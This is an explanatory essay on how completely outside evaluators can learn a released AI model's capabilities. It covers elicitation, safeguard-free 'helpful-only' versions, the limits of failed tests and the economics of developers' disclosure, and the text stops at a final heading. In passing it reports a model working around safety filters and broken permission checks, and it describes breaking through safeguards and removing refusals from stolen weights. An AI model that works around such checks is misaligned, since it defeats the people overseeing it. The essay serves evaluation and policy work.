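# How completely outside evaluators can know what a released AI model can do

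## Who holds information about what a released model can do

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. External evaluators, including government institutes, non-profit research groups, academics and hired auditors, try to work out what each model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. They start at a disadvantage because the developer has usually run tests that it does not publish, its staff have the most practice at getting good work out of the model, and it keeps versions that customers never see.

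A November 2026 release shows how a developer can know more about a model than an outside tester. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. If a tester with an ordinary account asks Fable to write code that exploits a security hole, a filter blocks the request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. The tester learns something about the filter and Opus 4.8, but nothing about how well the new model writes exploits. Anthropic has measured this with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Mythos solved 341 of the 869 tasks, not all of which have a solution,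 according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi. The figure comes from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests and risks. Anthropic will also have transcripts of the attempts and details of the set-up, most of which customers cannot see.

### Capability, and the access needed to measure it

A model's capability is what it can do with the best available prompting, tools, computing budget and further training, not what it usually does. If a model solves a hard problem in one of fifty attempts, and a program can pick out the correct attempt, the model has the capability, even though a user who asks once will almost always see it fail.

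Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the methods it was using in its first year or so: rewriting the prompt, adjusting settings such as how varied the outputs are, training the model further on examples from the field under test, breaking through safeguards, and building software around the model, called a harness. In one kind of AISI test, the model must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer, and the harness gives it search tools and helps it recover from errors. AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the best performance available to a well-motivated user.

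Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account controls that stop users from reaching some capabilities. Examples include the filter that passes an exploit request to Opus 4.8 and the vetting of Mythos customers.

Evaluators also differ in how far they can see into a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three grades:

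- Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any user of a chatbot does.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model gave to each possible next word, so that a tester can notice a right answer narrowly losing to a wrong one.
- White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter the internals, for example by changing the network's internal activity partway through a question and watching what happens to the answer.

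The grades don't specify which version of the model the evaluator is testing. Charnock and colleagues count work with a version without safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only", as black-box access as long as the evaluator only reads outputs. An evaluator studying a dangerous capability may well learn more from questioning that version than from partial access to the internals of the public one. AISI considers access to the helpful-only version essential.

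### One model, several answers

Customers buy a model together with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), filters, tools, and a computing budget that limits how long the model can work on a request. Each can change a test result even when the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

Safeguards can also lower scores on tasks they have no reason to block. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for the previous pair of products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity filters fired on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. When the filters of the earlier Fable 5 fired, the app notified users that Opus 4.8 had taken over, but the programming interface blocked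 the request by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Testers who scored those blocks as failed tasks would have understated what the model could do.

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions trigger the safeguards on average. The safeguards are a small nuisance for most customers, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities do nearly all of their work in sessions that trigger them.

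"Without safeguards" can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having "no safeguards" in one passage and more permissive safeguards in another. The second description fits the results better, since Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version to test whether the model could run a political manipulation campaign. So what the model can do differs for the public, for a vetted laboratory, and for a thief who copies the weights and trains the refusals away. Only what the thief could get it to do comes close to its capability in the strict sense.

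The answers also go out of date. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. A tester's experience with one product is therefore a poor guide to the next.

### The kinds of information and their holders

Five kinds of information bear most directly on capability. The developer holds the largest part of each, though seldom all of it.

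| Information | What an evaluator could learn from it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Scores on tests that outsiders cannot run, including failed and conflicting runs | The developer; selected evaluators see parts |
| Elicitation methods | Which prompts, settings and harnesses bring out the best performance | The developer's researchers; outside testers and heavy users, who find their own |
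| Safeguard-free versions | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | The developer, which lends them to some evaluators |
| Training data | Which hazardous subjects the training covered, and how heavily | The developer |
| Usage logs | How the model performs over very large numbers of real tasks | The developer, for a limited time; some customers |

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public could see only in summary: internal suites of research tasks, internal monitoring, and a survey on the use of the model inside the company.

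Knowledge of how to elicit a model's abilities is harder to hand over than a table of scores, because much of it is practical skill. AISI therefore asked for regular technical discussions with the company staff who have tested a model most, and for internal results to calibrate its own against. Customers develop this skill too. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to look for bugs in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. This is outside evidence about capability, but it reached the public as an endorsement in the launch publicity, without the underlying counts.

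Outsiders know very little about training data. Anthropic describes its data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* listed the June release's training data and methods, architecture, and number of parameters as undisclosed. Charnock and colleagues explain that if evaluators knew what proportion of the data dealt with, say, hazardous biology, and how much of that material had got past the developer's filters, they could guess which abilities to look for and design tests to match.

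Logs matter because small samples usually miss rare events. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outsider with 1,000 outputs from the same conditions would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one case. This example concerns conduct more than ability, but a small sample can miss a rare success in the same way. The developer's own logs are also incomplete. Anthropic retains no data from some business customers under their terms of use, and for the rest it keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

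Evaluators also withhold information from developers. AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it does not tell them its full methods. State bodies can draw on national-security expertise that companies lack. So a developer may not know exactly how its model performed on a government's test, or why the government found the result worrying.

### Four ways in which information goes missing

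Sometimes nobody holds the information, because no test has produced it. The most convincing way to find out whether a model helps people to do harm is to compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine. AISI notes that such studies take too much time and care to cover every field of concern, and that directly testing the ability to cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators use substitutes. A completed test can also fail to give an answer. In Anthropic's test of political manipulation, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared to have hit its ceiling, and its targets were simulated people, so it could not show how well the model manipulates real ones. Anthropic therefore classed the result as inconclusive.

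In other cases the developer has the information and withholds it. Outsiders can often tell that it is missing, as with Anthropic's parameter counts. Developers can have good reasons for withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for much deeper outside scrutiny but accepts that many details should stay confidential. It says companies already withhold the specifics of how a model might contribute to a biological or chemical attack.

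Selective reporting is worse for the reader, because the published results mislead about the rest. If a company ran twenty tests and published only the five most reassuring, its report would look the same as one from a company that ran only five. Charnock and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which a developer reports results only with the safeguards switched on. The results are accurate, but they make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues complain more generally that public information rarely shows whether a company has "softened or withheld" unfavourable findings. Anthropic states which configuration each test used, which addresses the confusion over safeguards but cannot show that the list of tests is complete.

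Lastly, a developer may share information with one evaluator and not with others. From August to October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also gave it a private version of a later risk report, as METR discloses in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In its public *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. An earlier Anthropic system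 card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR arrived at 1.9 and attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its data. Other evaluators cannot recalculate METR's figure without that data.

Access can also vary among evaluators of the same company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's list of what they may receive "based on what each evaluation needs", quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, and training and test data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, while Goodfire's announcement promises "deep access" without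 defining it. If two of these assessors reached different conclusions, readers would have trouble telling whether they had judged the same evidence differently or had seen different evidence.

### Testing the model or asking the developer

Outsiders can try to close these gaps by testing the model directly or by getting information from its developer. To get that information, they can read what the developer publishes, negotiate a private review, or use legal powers to demand documents and answers.

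Unlike a request for documents, direct testing can produce a result nobody yet has, and the evaluator doesn't have to take the developer's word for a score. But it reaches only the version on offer, with whatever elicitation the tester can manage, and a failed test is hard to interpret. Prompting also can't recover a full account of the training data or the usage logs. An outsider has to ask the developer for those, and much of the response will be developer assurance, meaning statements that an evaluator relies on without being able to check them fully. For example, OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful to know but which METR had to take on trust. If nobody ran a test, a request for documents can't return its result, although it is useful to learn that nobody ran it.

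In practice evaluators combine their own tests with what the developer tells them. METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. In the same assessment, as thezvi quotes it, METR repeated Anthropic's report that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR had received an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic has said that it deliberately limited the model's gains in some research skills during training. An evaluator would need both versions to measure the difference, and customers have only the released one.

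## What can be inferred from a failed test and from a developer's silence

If an outside tester asks a model to break into a practice computer and it succeeds, the tester knows that the model can break into that computer. If it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with those prompts and tools, in that many attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound.

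A missing result is also hard to interpret. If a developer publishes nothing about its model's knowledge of biological weapons, the result may have been alarming, or nobody may have run the test.

### The score and the ceiling

The asymmetry between success and failure follows from the definition of capability. Let M be the set of all elicitation methods available within some budget, where a method is a combination of prompt, harness, settings and further training. On a given task the model has a true success rate p(m) with each method m. Its capability C is the highest of those rates, while an evaluator, who has tried only a smaller set T, finds at most the score S:

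C = max p(m) over all methods m in M

S = max p(m) over the methods m in T

The methods evaluators try are among all the methods that could be used to test a model, so the best score they get cannot be higher than the best score possible. Trying another method can raise their best score or leave it unchanged. Their best score equals the best possible score only if they happened to try a method that achieves it, and they cannot tell from the scores whether they did.

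This ignores sampling error, which can push a reported score above the ceiling. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts ten times each, and the model's true success rate is 10% on every prompt. There is about a 77% chance that at least one prompt will produce three or more successes, and a tester who reports that prompt's score would overstate the capability. Running that prompt again and scoring only the new attempts corrects this.

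The ceiling also depends on what counts as elicitation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, warns that heavy fine-tuning on the kind of task being tested may give a model new abilities. Those abilities count if capability includes what further training can bring out, but then the evaluator has to specify how much training is allowed. A thief with a copy of the weights and a month of computing time has a larger M than a customer with a chat window, so the ceiling is higher for the thief.

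Even a success needs checking, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, remember it from training, or exploit a fault in the scoring. A genuine success proves that the model can do that task. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is much less clear how test performance carries over to real tasks, where the model may do considerably better.

### What fifty failures rule out

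Statistics can deal with one source of doubt, that the tester may have been unlucky. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 failures, solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 5.8%. A model with a higher true success rate would succeed at least once in 50 attempts more than 95% of the time.

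A 5.8% success rate could matter a great deal to someone who can make many attempts and check the results automatically. A test of 50 attempts will usually miss much lower rates. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no successes in 50 attempts is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. At the same rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 99%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence needs 598 attempts without a success.

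The calculation assumes that every attempt is at the same task under the same conditions. Evaluators often try many tasks once each, and the bound then applies to the average over tasks of that kind. Suppose a model always solves one type of problem that makes up 2% of the field, and fails at all the others. Fifty problems drawn at random from the field will include none of that type about 36% of the time, and the tester will then record no successes.

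### Methods nobody tried

More attempts with the same method cannot settle whether a different one would have worked. The formula works because each attempt is a random draw from the same process, so past attempts are evidence about the next. Elicitation methods are not drawn at random, because testers pick the ones they know and nobody has a complete list to sample from. The best method may also have little in common with the others. To put a number on the risk, an evaluator would have to know how likely an untried method is to work, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

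*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) contains a small example. A language model played a search game that it could complete only by submitting the target site together with a matching token. It attempted this move in 4 of 59 games, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on its rate of attempting the move. When the experimenters added one sentence to the opening instructions explaining how to complete the game, the model attempted the move in 42 of 58 games, or 72%. The 15% bound was valid for the first set of instructions but did not apply to the second. False verdicts also fell from 18 in 59 games to 0 in 58, though the paper does not treat this as proof that the true rate is zero. The formula above would allow a rate of up to 5%.

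Differences between harnesses can be even larger. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case involving CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. When a project called Naptime put it in a new harness, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart think that newer models, trained to work through long tasks by themselves, may depend less on the harness, though they call this very uncertain. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method covers only one test configuration.

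A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the test would detect the ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 17%. If the test would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is absent. That is right when nobody knows the detection rate, but failure on a test with a known high rate would be stronger evidence. Researchers can estimate the rate by hiding abilities in a model and checking whether testers find them.

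Evaluators worried about misuse need only be better at elicitation than the attackers they have in mind, which is easier than finding everything the model can do. Access to a version of the model without safeguards, or permission to train it further, can give them that advantage over an amateur. The advantage largely disappears if attackers can get the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a well-funded state. They also point out that the approach doesn't work for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester brought out. Further training helps only where testers have examples to train on, so it won't reliably reveal kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet.

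The same limits apply to the developer's own tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a company's capability result is also a lower bound, which an outsider with a better harness or more computing power can exceed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) sensibly advises policymakers to allow a safety margin above such results, but the results can't show how wide it should be. Developers don't publish everything they know, and even if one did, the model's maximum capability would still be unknown.

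### When silence gives away the worst

Economists have studied a simpler version of this situation, in which a seller knows the quality of a product and buyers don't. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) uses the example of a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but may not lie.

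If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the true number.

The argument applies to AI if a developer's result is a safety score between 0 and 1, where 0 is the most dangerous result possible and 1 the most reassuring. Suppose every score is equally likely and the developer wants outsiders to believe its model is as safe as possible. If no developer published anything, outsiders would assume an average score of 0.5. Every developer with a higher score would then gain by publishing. The remaining scores would average 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue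 down to zero.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The salesman discloses everything relevant whenever the buyer acts on each report and takes the salesman's motives into account. Milgrom notes that the proof requires, in effect, that the buyer be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

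Grossman's version requires that buyers can check the seller's statements after the sale at no cost, as they can with a count of apples but not with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Publishing the information must also cost the seller nothing, and buyers must know that the seller has it. Outsiders often cannot know whether a developer has the result of a particular test.

### When there may be nothing to report

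*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) explains that Dye assumes investors cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding a result from one who has none. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and get some benefit of the doubt.

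To see how large the benefit is, take the same safety scores and suppose the developer has a result with probability q. Outsiders know q, but not whether this developer has a result. A developer without a result can only stay silent. A developer with one will publish it if it is better than what outsiders would assume from silence, so it withholds any score below some cutoff t.

Outsiders who hear nothing have two possibilities to weigh:

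- The developer has no result, which has probability 1 − q. The score it would have got averages 1/2.
- The developer has a result below t, which has probability qt. Such scores average t/2.

Their estimate of the score is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

At the cutoff, a developer gains nothing either by publishing or by keeping quiet, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

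qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The cutoff is about 0.41 if q is 0.5 and about 0.24 if q is 0.9. Writing s for √(1 − q) simplifies the solution to t = s/(1 + s), so t falls towards zero as q approaches 1. The share of all developers that stay silent is s, and the share of silent developers that are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Cutoff (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers hiding a result | All developers hiding a result |
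|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

When only half of developers have a result, silence is weak evidence. It lowers outsiders' estimate of a developer's score from 0.50 to 0.41, and most silent developers have no result to hide. The estimate is right on average but wrong for nearly every individual developer. It is too high for those hiding results, whose scores average 0.21, and too low for those that never ran the test.

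The last column shows that the share of all developers hiding a result barely changes as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Developers with a result become much more willing to publish it, but more developers have one. More testing reduces the total amount of hiding only once testing is already common.

The exact numbers depend on all scores being equally likely. For other continuous distributions, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski give an equation that Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived from Dye's argument. The cutoff also falls as q rises for these distributions.

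### A duty to test, and a duty to publish

If outsiders know that every developer must test for a dangerous ability, and they trust that developers obey, q is close to 1 and a silent developer can't plausibly claim that it didn't test. At q = 0.99, a developer gains from withholding a score only if it is among the worst 9%. A duty to test has this effect even if the law doesn't require developers to publish their results.

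Outsiders do have to know about the testing, though. Suppose every developer tests, but outsiders still believe that only half do. They will read silence as a score of 0.41, as before, and the 41% of developers who score lower will stay silent. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a related conclusion about investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news the firm is willing to release. For AI, this suggests that a public list of the tests a developer has run would be useful even without the scores.

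Firms can also raise expectations themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 AI companies. Scores for openness about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic, which scored highest, had committed to sharing summaries with the public. Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities in some serious cases but had not committed to publishing results. Given those commitments, silence from Anthropic would have been more suspicious than silence from Google DeepMind. Expectations also depend on timing. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on these theories, notes that a firm should become more willing to release bad news as its earnings announcement approaches, since by then investors expect it to know its results. Outsiders could likewise expect a developer to know its test results by the day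 it releases a model.

A duty to publish test results without a duty to test can backfire. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) argue in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that sellers might choose not to test only when disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller that could easily have tested but reports no result appears to be hiding a bad one. If sellers must publish any result they have, a seller's claim to have none becomes believable, so it can protect itself by not testing.

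Even a strict duty to test can't bring q to 1, because some tests don't give a usable answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive, and who can pass off a bad result as an inconclusive one by saying nothing. Anthropic published its inconclusive finding on political manipulation, but a less open company could have left out a bad finding and let readers assume the test was inconclusive. If one test in five is inconclusive, q cannot exceed 0.8 and the cutoff cannot fall below 0.31.

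### Framed results, weak tests and harmful disclosures

In all these arguments the seller either publishes a number or keeps quiet, but an AI developer can also choose which tests to report, which version of the model to report on, and how much detail to give. Milgrom considers a salesman whose buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. In the earlier example, a company runs 20 tests and publishes the five most reassuring. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those five will average about 0.86, although all 20 average 0.5. A reader who knows that there were 20 tests can at least conclude that the other 15 scored no higher than the lowest published score. Milgrom also suggests studying buyers who don't know how many pieces of data there are, but doesn't solve that problem.

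Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold also leaves out how far above or below it the model scored. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to measure. The buyers in Grossman's apple example would read "below our danger threshold" as "only just below it". That inference is a reasonable default when the developer could safely have given the score but chose not to.

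Weak elicitation is a more serious problem for the theory. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a developer knows only what its own tests have revealed. If the safety score is the share of flaws that a model fails to exploit, GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.95 with a 5% success rate and 0.29 with the 71% rate it reached using the Naptime harness. At q = 0.5, a developer would publish the first score and withhold the second. A developer that published the 0.95 would have met a duty to test and told the truth, but readers would still badly misjudge the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their elicitation conditions with the score and present the score as a lower bound. Readers could then discount a result obtained with a poor harness.

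Developers have more incentive to test weakly in some fields than in others. A model's skill at finding software bugs attracts customers, so developers have a commercial reason to measure it well. Few customers will pay for knowledge of pathogens, and a high score in that field mostly brings restrictions and bad publicity. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities when a biology result is reassuring than when a coding result is impressive.

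Publishing can also do harm. Jiang's slides describe a theory by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia in which everybody knows the firm has a result, but disclosing it harms the firm. With the safety scores above and a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, developers withhold every score below 0.2, even though q is 1. If q is 0.9, the same loss raises the cutoff from 0.24 to 0.35. The loss may come from helping competitors or from helping people who want to misuse the model. The harm from misuse is probably greatest for the worst results, since a detailed account of how a model assisted with a pathogen is the most useful to an attacker. Withholding such a result may be both responsible and convenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the decision.

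Organizations with no product to protect withhold results for the same reason. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, explains in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) that it published overall grades but not each system's results by type of hazard, partly because it could not retract them once they were public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a way to keep dangerous details out of public reports. The developer gets a limited time to request redactions, but the outside evaluator keeps editorial control.

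### How an outside success can draw out a result

Direct testing can also change what a developer is willing to publish. Suppose q is 0.5 and an outside tester gets a model to complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. The model's safety score can then be no higher than 0.5. If every score from 0 to 0.5 is still equally likely, the earlier calculation applies on a scale half as long, so the cutoff for publishing falls from 0.41 to 0.21. A developer with a score of 0.3, which would have stayed silent before the test, now gains by publishing because outsiders would assume a lower score if it didn't.

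Economists have found similar effects in financial markets. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, show that public information can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the common intuition. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then reveal that matters are less bad than feared, the managers had probably been withholding the information. With AI developers, this inference depends on when the company ran its test, since it can run a new one within days of an outsider's announcement.

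A failed outside test puts no such pressure on the developer to disclose. It doesn't rule out any of the better scores. If outsiders find it reassuring, they will rate a silent developer's model more highly, which gives the developer more reason to stay silent.

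## What developers publish about their models' capabilities

Anyone without a private arrangement with a developer learns about a new model's dangerous abilities mainly from the model's system card. These documents vary widely. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared the reports of seven companies. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 122 pages long, while Meta's for Llama 4 Maverick was under 15, with about one page on the most serious risks. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3.

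Other researchers have made similar comparisons using different samples and scoring methods. These comparisons all measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a good deal from what the companies tested.

### Which dangers the reports cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest edition of a survey that comes out about twice a year. Staff at the institute take each company's flagship model, read what the company has published, send it a questionnaire, and record which dangerous capabilities it reports having tested. Seven outside experts then grade the companies. The grades mix many things, from whistleblowing policies to military contracts, so the tables underneath them give a better picture of what outsiders can learn about capability. On biological and chemical weapons, the entries changed as follows over a year:

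| Edition | Companies that reported test results | Companies that mentioned tests but gave no results | Companies that gave no details of any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Meta | DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | Meta | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai (the former Zhipu AI) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | None | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |

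Meta improved most. For Llama 4, it had said only that experts had assessed whether the model could help people attack with such weapons. For its 2026 model, Muse Spark, it published more than 50 pages of risk test results, with numbers and comparisons to other models. The group of companies that gave no details grew by one because the institute added Mistral, a French company, to its sample.

Companies report less about capabilities outside biology and cybersecurity. In the 2026 edition, xAI reports no tests of whether its model can do AI research, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 doesn't mention manipulation. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial measuring how much its current flagship helps people do harm. Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Google drew on early results from an outside laboratory's trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

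A company can also test one version and release another. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions they had tested.

### What the most detailed reports leave out

A tick in a table doesn't show whether the test was any good. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked much more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

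They scored the reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks that all three had helped to write. It covers details such as how many questions a test had, who or what graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, and how well human experts did. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the totals are out of 23. Usually two of the three scored each test independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

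Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

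The missing details can change what a result means. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% in a format where the model picks one correct answer. The test's maker, SecureBio, later recommended a harder format, where the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made the recommendation, but readers of the report had no warning that the easier format might not show an improvement.

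Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared it with human experts, using scores from other publications, and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than the model. Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning.

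This is a small sample in one field, and the scoring involved judgement. Less open companies would presumably do worse, since Reed and colleagues excluded reports with too little information to score. They thought reports were becoming more detailed.

### How hard the developer tried

Readers need the elicitation details to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

Reporting on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, has improved. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 tables show that Meta allowed up to 30 attempts at each challenge in one hacking benchmark, and that OpenAI reported whether GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 tries. Meta also disclosed that it ran sensitive biology tests without external tools, and called the results a lower bound. xAI disclosed only that it had removed the safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to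 a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more detail. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai described no elicitation.

Even the better descriptions of tests seldom include enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. They checked for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer and the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

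Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' database entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. I think that zero is weak evidence that developers left the settings out of their reports, because much of the database comes from standard testing software and scraped leaderboards. A setting that a developer mentions in the prose of a long report could easily be missing from it.

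Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairings had scores from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be sampling noise, which the threshold doesn't account for, but readers can't tell how many without the settings.

### Scores for transparency in general

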